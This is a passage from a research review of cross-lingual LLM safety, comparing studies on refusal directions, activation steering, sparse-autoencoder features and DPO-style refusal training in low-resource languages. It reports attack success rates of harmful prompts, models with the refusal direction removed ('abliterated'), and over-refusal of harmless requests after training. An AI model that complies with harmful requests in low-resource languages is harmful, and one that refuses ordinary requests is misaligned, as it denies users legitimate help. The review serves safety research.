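However, in all three models, harmful prompts scored lower on average in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range where the model refuses. Adding the direction back restored much of the refusal, but low-resource languages needed it added at a higher strength than high-resource ones to reach peak refusal. Some prompts were not refused at any strength. Aziz and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than their title suggests, that a complete absence of harm information cannot explain many of the failures.

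### How much of the English signal remains

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a much bleaker conclusion. They studied Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Their harmful prompts come from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these prompts, then wrote a second, localised version of each with more natural wording and local references.

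At layer 16, Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average activation of harmless English prompts from that of harmful ones to get an English shift, r. They did the same in each African language to get another shift, rₗ. Their main measure is the share of the English shift that the other language retains:

retained component = 100 × (r · rₗ) / (r · r)

The dot denotes the inner product, as in the score vᵀh. A value of 100% means harmful prompts in the other language move as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means no movement along it, and a negative value means movement the opposite way. The table gives the retained component in percent, first for literal translations and then for localised prompts.

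| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7 / 2.4 | 5.8 / 4.9 | 8.6 / 6.6 |
| Hausa | −0.6 / −2.9 | −1.6 / −3.7 | 1.0 / −2.2 |
| Amharic | 2.1 / 1.9 | −7.4 / −7.6 | −1.2 / 0.5 |
| Swahili | −7.4 / −7.7 | 27.3 / 27.7 | −1.1 / −2.3 |

Only Llama in Swahili retains more than 10%. Localising the prompts made little consistent difference, so cultural references are probably not the main reason for the low values. Oppong and colleagues take the results as strong evidence against a universal, language-independent representation of harm, at least in these four languages.

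Oppong and colleagues also measured refusal without an AI judge, by computing the probability that a model would produce one of a fixed list of stock refusals, in English or the language of the prompt. This probability averaged about 1%, and only 0.2% in Swahili. Aziz and colleagues, who used an AI judge, found that Qwen refused 22.9% of harmful Swahili prompts and Llama 38.6%. The two teams used different prompts, and Oppong and colleagues' average covers other models too, but a difference this large suggests that the list misses most refusals.

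### How both results can hold

The retained component can be small even when the AUC is high. Suppose that harmless English prompts score 2 on average along the English direction, harmful ones score 10, and the model refuses above 6. In a low-resource language, the averages are 2.0 and 2.7, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2.

The retained component is the part of rₗ that lies along r, divided by the length of r. The English shift is 8 and the low-resource shift is 0.7, so the retained component is 0.7 / 8, or 8.75%. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC is about 0.99, because a gap of 0.7 is large relative to the spread. But the model refuses almost nothing, because the refusal level of 6 is more than 16 standard deviations above the harmful average. The harm information is therefore nearly intact by Aziz and colleagues' measure, although over 90% of it is gone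 by Oppong and colleagues' measure.

The retained component depends only on averages, so it can't show whether the groups overlap. If the standard deviation in the example were 2 instead of 0.2, the retained component would still be 8.75%, but the AUC would fall to about 0.60. A retained component below 10% can therefore occur with either a usable signal or a nearly useless one.

The example does not explain the negative values. A negative value means the average harmful prompt scores lower than the average harmless one, which would normally put the AUC below 0.5. Both teams tested Qwen and Llama in Swahili and Amharic, and the retained component for literal translations is negative in three of the four combinations. Aziz and colleagues found AUC far above chance in all four. Differences in method may matter. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to get their direction and read Llama six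 layers earlier, although the teams read Qwen only one layer apart.

A more likely cause is the choice of harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless prompts into every language, whereas Oppong and colleagues took theirs from one dataset for English, a parallel corpus for Twi and other instruction collections for Amharic, Hausa and Swahili. Each shift therefore also includes other differences between the harmful prompts and that language's harmless ones, such as topic, length and style, which could hide or reverse a harm signal.

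The other published figures support the same conclusion. The retained component equals the cosine similarity of the two shifts multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. Dividing the retained component by the cosine similarity shows that the shifts in African languages are 28% to 60% as long as the English ones, so harmful and harmless prompts differ considerably inside the model. Most of this difference is at right angles to the English direction. It could be a separate representation of harm in each language, or the difference between two datasets.

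The same problem affects Oppong and colleagues' finding that literal and localised prompts produce nearly identical shifts, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996. They take this as a sign of shared meaning, but both shifts subtract the same harmless average. If that average is far from both sets of harmful prompts, the shifts will look alike whatever the prompts mean. Aziz and colleagues have the better-controlled experiment on whether harm remains readable, although native speakers did not correct their translations.

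### Understanding may fail as well

Native speakers who read the models' answers for Oppong and colleagues found serious language problems. Qwen2.5 answered Twi prompts in French and produced corrupted script in Amharic. Oppong and colleagues still argue that models sometimes understand a request and comply anyway. They cite Mistral's reply to a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods, and describe the reply as coherent and grammatical. But according to the annotation printed beside that example, Mistral failed to understand the literal prompt and had limited understanding of the localised one, so the example is poor evidence that models recognise harm without refusing it.

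Garbled answers also complicate Aziz and colleagues' refusal rates. They told the judge to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless the replies clearly declined. Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic, but some of the other 95.6% of replies may have been nonsense rather than help. A model can also have a low ASR without refusing often. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either deflected by citing language or were unusable.

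### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A serious objection to the finding that harm remains readable is that the test was too easy. The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions that have little in common with requests for malware, so a readout could separate the two groups by topic or wording without detecting harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with XSTest, whose harmless prompts use the vocabulary of dangerous ones.

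In both Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a logistic regression classifier trained on English activations was applied unchanged to nine other languages. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, following work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmfulness and refusal lie along separate directions. The table gives AUC for a selection of languages.

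| Language | Qwen, ordinary harmless prompts | Qwen, look-alikes | Aya, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

When the harmless prompts were ordinary ones, the classifier worked almost perfectly in every language, much as Aziz and colleagues found. When they resembled harmful ones, it became much weaker in Telugu and Swahili, and hardly better than chance in Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm degrades in low-resource languages, and that moving a threshold may only exploit the weak signal that is left. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* also attributes failures in low-resource languages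 to too little separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

Poor translation could produce the same pattern, since it may lose the contrast between killing a person and killing a computer process. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured their overlap with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly the same overlap, but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This makes poor translation a less likely explanation, though character overlap is a crude test of whether a translation kept a subtle contrast. The number of tokens per word may also matter. Once they accounted for it and translation quality, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant, but nine languages are too few to separate these effects.

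Another weakness is that Balani and Panda chose the layer that worked best in English for each test. In Qwen, this was layer 13 of 28 for ordinary harmless prompts and layer 23 for look-alikes. Late layers group prompts by language more than middle ones do, so part of the collapse may come from applying the classifier at too late a layer. The paper also confusingly describes the 200 "harmful" prompts in its main test as safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. This is probably a slip, because XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones.

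Even so, the results limit what we can conclude from a high AUC. In low-resource languages, models can still tell a request for bomb-making instructions from a request for a recipe, but their ability to tell a dangerous request from an innocent one on the same subject transfers much less, particularly to Amharic.

### A gate that decides when to steer

Aziz and colleagues built a repair on the assumption that the harm signal is present but too low. It combines a classifier with a steering step and does not change the weights.

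The classifier starts from the separate harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages, which Aziz and colleagues reduce to ten shared axes. A logistic regression takes a prompt's position on these axes and returns a number g(x), which is higher for prompts that look more harmful. In the main version, 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language join the training data and help set a threshold τ. The model's activation h then changes as follows:

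if g(x) > τ: h′ = h + λv

otherwise: h′ = h − v vᵀh

The dose λ is the gap between the upper quartile of harmful scores and the lower quartile of harmless scores in high-resource languages. In the invented example, λ would be slightly more than 8. The gate would raise a harmful prompt's score from 2.7 to nearly 11, well above the refusal level, and set a harmless prompt's score to 0.

Aziz and colleagues compared the gate with two existing steering methods. CAST adds a refusal vector whenever a prompt's activation is similar enough to a condition vector. AdaSteer combines two vectors and adjusts their strength to each prompt. The table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless prompts, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages. The results in the last three columns use the 64 examples in the target language.

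| Model | Unmodified | Gate, high-resource data only | Gate | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 | 15.4 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 63.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 | 22.5 | 1.3 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 | 33.6 | 6.8 |

The gate raised refusal of harmful prompts from 43.9% in the unmodified models to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. The gap between the two rates therefore widened by 20.5 points, from 34.0 to 54.5. This gain is a better measure of the gate's value than its lead over CAST, because CAST's gap of 33.6 is no improvement on the unmodified models. AdaSteer did worst, partly because Aziz and colleagues retrained it on PolyRefuse, but even with its own training data it averaged about 29, still below the unmodified models.

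The version with only high-resource data is the fair test of transfer to held-out languages. It helped Qwen and Gemma considerably but made Llama worse. The classifier for Llama needs examples from the target language to set the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. For Gemma, examples from a different low-resource language are often enough. Its classifiers calibrated on one such language did almost as well on the others as on that language, with an average F1 (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.908 against 0.912. For Llama, the score fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

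The gate also worked on harmful prompts from IndoSafety, which native speakers wrote or edited in two forms of Indonesian and three regional languages. Refusal rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. The results are therefore less likely to depend on prompts machine-translated from English. The team did not report how often the gate made the models refuse harmless requests in these languages.

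### What the gate cannot repair

The remaining failures differ by model. Of the harmful prompts that Gemma still did not refuse, the classifier had labelled 94% as harmless, so the steering step pushed them away from refusal. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of such prompts as harmful, but adding the direction did not produce a refusal. Llama's failures were split about evenly between these two types.

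Qwen's results in Amharic are the clearest case of recognising harm without refusing it. The classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts, but 52.1% of all harmful prompts were flagged, steered and still not refused. Changing the classifier's threshold cannot help with these prompts because it already flags them. Either the later layers do not turn the signal into a refusal in Amharic, or Qwen cannot write a coherent refusal in that language. The judge would count both as non-refusals.

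Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are another likely weak point. Aziz and colleagues calibrated and tested the gate with ordinary harmless prompts, so their 12.7% refusal rate may be too low an estimate for requests such as a Swahili question about how to kill a computer process. Given Balani and Panda's results, the classifier would probably flag many such requests, and the large dose would then make the model refuse them.

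Aziz and colleagues report that the gate did not reduce accuracy on a translated version of MMLU. But the unmodified models scored only 23% to 35% on these four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, so the test could not have revealed much damage. Measured harmless refusal also depends on the judge. For Qwen, it rose by an average of 12 points in the four low-resource languages checked when the team replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3Guard, a moderation model.

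The gate needs access to activations, so outsiders can't add it to a closed model. It also gives the model no new knowledge of local kinds of harm, and Aziz and colleagues don't present it as a substitute for multilingual safety training.

### Steering African languages without a gate

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* shows what happens without a classifier. Its method extracts a direction v from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts, then raises the score of every activation below a chosen level α up to that level:

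h′ = h + max(0, α − vᵀh) v

If a harmful and a harmless prompt both score below α, the operation gives them the same score. In the invented example, α = 7 would move both 2.7 and 2.0 to 7. This erases the difference that Aziz and colleagues' classifier uses, so the model can respond differently to the two prompts only by using other information in their activations.

Sometimes that information is apparently enough. In Igala, a Nigerian language, refusal of harmful prompts rose by 75 points in Mistral-7B and 49 in Qwen2.5-7B, and both models refused only 6% of harmless prompts. In Hausa, Qwen's refusal of harmful prompts rose by 51 points, but it also refused half of the harmless ones. Llama-3-8B refused nearly all harmless prompts in every language tested. A variant that uses a single learned feature in place of v disturbed Llama's outputs less, but the experiments did not directly measure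 how often Llama refused harmless prompts under this variant.

One annotator checked responses by hand and found that most apparent refusals from the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models were statements of uncertainty about the language, so these models' gains are upper limits. Llama-3.1-70B did better, and 92% of its checked refusals in Yoruba were genuine. The paper reports near-total recovery for that model in four languages, but gives no refusal rates for harmless requests.

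Several of its figures also conflict. The paper reports that Llama-3-8B refused 30% of harmful prompts in Igbo before steering and gained another 80 points with it, which would total 110%. It says that steering fails in Arabic on every model, but a table in its appendix shows a gain of 21 points on Llama-3-8B. The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% in Arabic without steering, while Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5%. The results suggest that an English direction can trigger refusal in these languages, but they are too imprecise to rank methods or languages.

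### Safety features mixed with language

Steering along one direction could also change something other than refusal. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for such side effects. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognisable property of the text.

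They tested the same three models as Aziz and colleagues, in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. At each layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language. They paired each harm feature with its most similar language feature and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would score close to zero.

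In the last third of the layers, the average was 0.30 in Llama and 0.34 in Qwen, with a high of 0.57 for Hindi in Qwen. In Gemma it ranged from 0.08 to 0.13. Removing the five harm features while the models answered Hindi prompts lowered the share of harmful answers from 27% to 8% in Llama and from 51% to 20% in Qwen. However, many of these answers were no longer in Hindi, and about a fifth or more were not fully fluent. Gemma's answers stayed in Hindi, and 95% were fluent. The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so some of the apparent improvement in Llama and Qwen may come from broken text.

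An additional experiment gives causal evidence for the connection. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the Vietnamese harmless-answer features in Qwen and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones, the share of output lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. When they repeated the experiment with safety features nearly perpendicular to the language features, the share changed by only about 1 point. The second version also reduced harmful answers less, from 19.6% to 17.2%, compared with 15.6% in the first.

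Gemma also refuses most often in low-resource languages, which would fit with safety features transferring better when they depend less on language. Three models are too few to establish this, and the comparison is somewhat uneven because Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own autoencoders for Llama and Qwen but used existing ones of another design for Gemma. That difference might affect how separate the features look. They also tested none of the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues used.

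English safety features overlapped least with those of other languages in the late layers of all three models. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, but the features that best predicted harmful or harmless answers were mostly in the late layers. When training uses only English, a loss that strengthens the features most predictive of refusal may therefore strengthen some that other languages barely use.

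### Recalibration or new data

How to repair refusal in a language depends on whether harmful and harmless prompts remain separable. In the invented example with a standard deviation of 0.2, a threshold of 2.35 would catch 96% of harmful prompts and flag 4% of harmless ones. The repair would require only enough examples to find that threshold, without teaching the model anything new about the language. With a standard deviation of 2, the same threshold would catch 57% of harmful prompts and flag 43% of harmless ones. Moving the threshold would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so the model would need training data in the language to learn the distinction.

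Most low-resource languages seem to fall between these cases. Aziz and colleagues' results favour recalibration for blatant requests. For ambiguously worded requests, Balani and Panda's results favour new data, because they suggest that the signal is partial in Swahili and Telugu and almost absent in Amharic. Before choosing a method, a developer could measure AUC in the target language using harmless prompts that share the topics and vocabulary of the harmful ones.

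Qwen's failures in Amharic need a different remedy, because steering does not produce a refusal even when the classifier detects harm. Training, unlike a threshold, can change the later layers that turn a signal into text. But activation-level training without Amharic data can build only on distinctions the model already makes in Amharic, and it may do little for a model that cannot write the language coherently.

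## What training on refusal text achieves across languages

Training on refusal text is simpler than training on activations because it doesn't require choosing a layer or direction. The possible gain from an activation-based method depends on the languages in the training set. Training on English refusal text has produced refusals in many other European languages, and training on text in 44 languages has produced them in most of 16 others, but text-based training has worked less well in Zulu and Hausa.

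### Putting refusal back with DPO

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* introduced RefusEU, a dataset of harmful prompts in 12 European languages. Each prompt comes with a refusal for the model to prefer and a harmful reply for it to avoid. Language models wrote the prompts directly in each language instead of translating them from English. The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on this data, then tested them on 1,400 other prompts per language.

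The experiments started from versions of the models whose refusal direction other developers had already removed. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to only 2% of the test prompts in the six high-resource languages, so more training could hardly show an effect there. Any refusal in Italian might also come from Meta's earlier safety training. With the direction removed, average ASR starts at 59% to 69%, and any later fall must come from DPO.

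However, removing a direction does not undo everything that a model learned in safety training. The two models' activations may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in all 12 languages, in which case DPO only has to link that distinction to refusal again. This is probably easier than teaching refusal to a model that never had it, so the experiment may overstate how well refusal transfers. The 8B model is also a community release, NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, which may differ from Meta's model in other ways besides the missing direction.

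The table gives average ASR in percent. The high-resource languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The others, which the paper calls low-resource, are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
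| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

English-only training worked surprisingly well. In the 11 languages it left out, average ASR fell from 58% to 2.7% for the 8B model and from 67% to 5.6% for the 70B model. The paper nevertheless concludes that English alone is not enough. The 70B results support this conclusion, because ASR remained at 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, and training on all twelve languages brought both below 2%. The 8B results do not, because training on all twelve languages gave the highest average ASR of the four runs, although the paper states that it gave the lowest ASR for both models.

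These languages are also a fairly easy test. All twelve are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, and even Latvian has far more text online than Yoruba or Khmer. The test prompts come from the same pipeline as the training prompts. The two moderation models that filtered the training pairs also judged the answers, with GPT-4o-mini settling disagreements, so the models learned to produce the kind of refusals that the judges had already approved.

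### More languages or more training?

Each language contributes 2,889 pairs, so the run on all twelve languages has twelve times as much data as the English-only run. All runs went through their data three times with the same settings, so the English-only run updated the weights about a twelfth as many times. The 70B model's weakness in Slovenian after English-only training could therefore come from the missing languages or from too little training. A run with about 241 pairs in each of the twelve languages, or one with 34,668 English pairs, would separate the two explanations, but the paper includes neither.

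It does include a separate run of the 8B model for each language, each with 2,889 pairs. These runs allow a fair comparison of source languages, but they can't show whether a mixture is better than one language. The table gives ASR in percent for half of the languages.

| Training language | ASR in that language | Average ASR in the other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 |
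| German | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Polish | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 |

The untrained model gave harmful answers to about 60% of prompts, and training on any one language lowered that rate in the others. Transfer was asymmetric, though. After training on English, the model gave harmful answers to 6% of Latvian prompts, while after training on Latvian it gave harmful answers to 35% of English ones. Ivanova's removal experiments had the same asymmetry, with the English direction controlling refusal in Bashkir but not the reverse. If a model represents Latvian less well than English, the rule it learns from Latvian examples may be tied more closely to their wording. The quality of the training pairs might also matter. In a manual review of 100 pairs per language, every preferred answer was a proper refusal, but the reply to avoid was dangerous in only 63% of the Latvian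 pairs, compared with 93% of the English ones. German had the lowest share, at 57%, yet transferred well, so pair quality cannot be the whole explanation.

### Refusals in the wrong language

Much of the 8B model's apparent transfer involved answering in a different language from the prompt. Before training, the model answered in the prompt's language about 91% of the time. After English-only training, it did so for 45% of German prompts, 41% of Czech prompts and 23% of Slovak prompts. Even after training on all twelve languages, it answered only 22% of French prompts in French.

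Two of the single-language runs suggest that switching language may have helped the model refuse. After training on French, its ASR in Slovak was 1.9%, but only 7.6% of its answers were in Slovak. After training on Italian, it answered in Slovak 79% of the time, and its ASR was 25%. A refusal in the wrong language still withholds the harmful content, but it is a worse answer for the user and isn't evidence that the model has learned to refuse in Slovak.

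The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language after English-only training, so its results are a better guide to what English refusal text can achieve when a model does this. They also leave more room for improvement.

DPO had little effect on general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a translated multiple-choice test that the researchers ran in 11 languages, the 8B model scored 52.4% before training and between 52.0% and 52.4% after it. The 70B model fell from 73.0% to 72.7% at worst. But a multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model has begun to refuse ordinary requests, and RefusEU contains nothing to discourage such refusals, because all its prompts are harmful and the preferred answer is always a refusal.

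The researchers did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests. Their closest test used 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request, and another model scored the responses from 1 to 5 for correctness. After training on all twelve languages, the 70B model's average score in the low-resource group fell from 4.15 to 3.31. Unnecessary refusals or poorer writing could have caused the drop.

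Neuwinger and colleagues later ran the public RefusEU version of Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail and found an average ASR of 0.0% in languages other than English, compared with 3.3% for Meta's model. The tested languages included Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, none of which is in RefusEU. As before, it is unclear whether refusal transferred almost perfectly from European languages to these or the model had started to refuse nearly everything, because the results do not include its refusal rate on harmless prompts.

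### An earlier success with toxic text

English-only DPO had already transferred to other languages in 2024, though on a different task. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used it to train six models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, to avoid toxic language. The training data was 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. The result was an exception to the common view at the time that safety training in English did little for other languages.

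Li and colleagues then gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each, 20 tokens long. For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the probability that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama-3-8B, it fell less, from 64.2% to 20.1%. They suspect the drop was smaller because they trained fewer than 2% of the parameters in the larger models.

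They also looked for the mechanism. The small network in each layer contains thousands of units called neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream when it responds to a certain pattern in the activation. Some neurons respond to toxic prompts in several languages and add vectors that promote toxic words in several languages. These neurons became much less active after DPO on English text. So a loss that depended only on the probability of English text weakened a mechanism that many languages share.

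But avoiding toxic text is easier than refusing a request. A model passes the toxicity test if its next 20 tokens contain no abuse, even if they are rambling or incoherent, and the continuations did become less fluent after training. To refuse a request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, even when it is politely worded, and then write a suitable reply. A guide to tax fraud might contain no toxic words, so suppressing the neurons that promote insults would not stop a model from writing one.

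The two tasks also ranked the training sets differently in the RefusEU experiments. The researchers tested their 8B models on RTP-LX, the source of the toxic openings in the 2024 study. English-only training gave the lowest average ASR, 1.0%, compared with 2.2% for training on all twelve languages and 18.1% before training. Training on more languages did not help on toxic text, although it helped the 70B model considerably on harmful requests.

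Even for toxic text, transfer was uneven. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Li and colleagues found that transfer was stronger in languages where a model could more reliably use its internal representations to match English sentences to their translations. They suggested that this matching is less reliable when the model has seen less text in the language. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández later reported in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* that the amount of pretraining data in a language predicts how well such training transfers to it. If refusal follows the same pattern, English-only text training will be least effective in languages with little pretraining data, where it is most needed.

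### Sixteen languages left out of training

Neuwinger and colleagues tried a much broader mixture. Well-behaved models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so the team built their dataset, MSAFETEMP, using templates. A model replaces the dangerous words in an English prompt with a labelled slot, such as "illicit substance", and translates the resulting template. It then fills the slot in the new language.

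Filling the slot with something innocent produces a harmless prompt with almost the same wording. Training on both kinds pushes a model to rely on a request's meaning instead of its form. Refusal of these harmless prompts is also a stricter measure than refusal of everyday instructions, which Balani and Panda found too easy to tell apart from harmful requests.

The training data cover 44 languages and the HarmBench test covers 60, so 16 languages are held out. The team trained each model with SFT on refusals, helpful answers to harmless prompts and a large amount of general instruction data, then with DPO on answers the model had generated itself. For Apertus, an open Swiss model, more than 90% of the DPO pairs taught the model to prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal. The table gives rates in percent before and after both stages. The paper reports refusal of harmless prompts for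 each language but gives no held-out average, so the last column is the mean of the figures for the 16 held-out languages.

| Model | ASR, trained languages | ASR, held-out languages | Harmless refusal, held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 6.9 → 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.0 → 6.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.3 → 14.1 |

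The results for Apertus and Llama are good evidence that refusal transferred. ASR in the held-out languages fell almost as far as in the trained ones, and refusal of harmless prompts changed little. Olmo's result is much weaker because its ASR in held-out languages fell by 11.8 points, but its refusal of harmless prompts rose by the same amount. In Belarusian, it refused 36% of harmless prompts after training, up from 9%. Some of the harmless labels are doubtful, but they were the same before and after training, so they cannot explain the increase.

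Many of the held-out languages have a close relative in the training set. Galician is close to Portuguese, Bosnian to Croatian and Serbian, and Luxembourgish to German. Apertus improved least in Zulu, where ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%, and in Hausa, where it fell from 11.1% to 6.9%. Its ASR in the other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.4%, barely above the average for the trained ones. Llama's highest held-out ASR after training was also in Zulu, at 6.4%, down from 26.9%.

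Training data in the language itself made a large difference for African languages. Yoruba and Amharic were both in the training set, and Apertus's ASR fell from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 31.8% to 1.3% in Amharic. But its refusal rate on harmless Yoruba requests rose from zero to 27%, so part of the drop in Yoruba came from refusing more of everything. Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, possibly because the model wrote Amharic too poorly before training to give a harmful answer, and training improved its Amharic more than its safety.

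The method also lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.0% to 68.5%, and its score on MMLU from 72.0% to 63.6%. These drops are far larger than any in the RefusEU experiments, though the two teams used different training data and different versions of MMLU. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that their mix of general instruction data may partly explain the drops.

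With such a broad training set, an activation-based method could lower average held-out ASR by only 2 or 3 more points. It might still do better in Zulu and Hausa, or avoid the needless refusals and the loss of mathematical ability. It could lower ASR by more when the training set is narrow, like the three-language one that left ASR high in Swahili in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Neuwinger and colleagues did not vary the number of training languages, so their results do not show how many a developer would need.

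### Matching the English reward gap

Even when the training set includes the tested language, the result still depends on how the model learns from the text. Distillation trains one model on answers written by another. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that training open models on a stronger model's refusals in several languages made them easier to jailbreak.

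*MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness of multilingual refusal data, which is that most of it is machine-translated. A clumsy Swahili translation of a refusal is a poor target for SFT, and DPO is also sensitive to such noise. The method, multilingual reward gap optimisation, uses the translated answers but takes its target from the model's behaviour in English.

The method needs a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻ to the same question x, in English and in the language to be improved. It begins by measuring how strongly the model favours the safe answer:

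RG = (1 / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (1 / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x)

RG is the reward gap, and |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals, so without the division by length they would look less probable merely because they have more tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap is 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. The typical token of a safe answer is therefore about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as that of an unsafe answer in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili.

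Training then moves the gap in the other language towards the English one:

loss on the target language = ( β RG(target) − RG(English) )²

The English gap for each question comes from the frozen original model, so this target stays fixed during training. If β is 1, the loss for the average Swahili question starts at (0.05 − 1.58)², or 2.34. It falls to 0.34 when the Swahili gap reaches 1.0 and to zero at 1.58, then rises if the gap widens further. The DPO loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the gap grows.

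A further term protects the model's ability in English by penalising any change in its activations on English prompts:

loss on English = ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, and h₀ is the corresponding activation in the original model. So MPO also uses activations, although its safety target consists entirely of text probabilities.

Results on 100 questions in six languages suggest that the gap matters, with a smaller gap generally accompanying a higher ASR. Llama's ASR was 9% in English (gap 1.58), 15% in Arabic (gap 0.60) and 57% in Swahili. The relationship is only approximate, since Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly larger gap in Swahili than in Bengali (0.20 and 0.14) but also a higher ASR (98% and 69%).

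For the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues translated 100 English preference pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. Every method in the comparison used the same 700 pairs, including the English originals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail in percent. The average covers English and five of the six target languages.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Average | Bengali | Swahili |
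|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| SFT | 22.3 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| DPO | 14.7 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| MPO | 6.0 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

SFT and DPO left ASR in Swahili practically unchanged, even though a seventh of their data was in Swahili. MPO reduced it by more than two-thirds. On Gemma-2-9B, which was safer to begin with, MPO lowered average ASR from 11.0% to 6.8%, while DPO lowered it only to 10.6%. MPO also preserved general ability, as Llama's average score on a translated MMLU fell only from 45.4% to 44.7%. These results show that two text-based methods can get very different results from the same small amount of target-language data. They are not evidence of transfer to held-out languages, because all the languages were in the training set.

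Much of the improvement seems to come from the target. When the team replaced the English gap with the Arabic one, Llama's average ASR rose from 6.0% to 17.0%. With the Swahili gap it was 44.5%, worse than with no training. A fixed target of 1.58 for every question brought only limited gains, so it helps to base each question's target on how clear-cut the question is in English.

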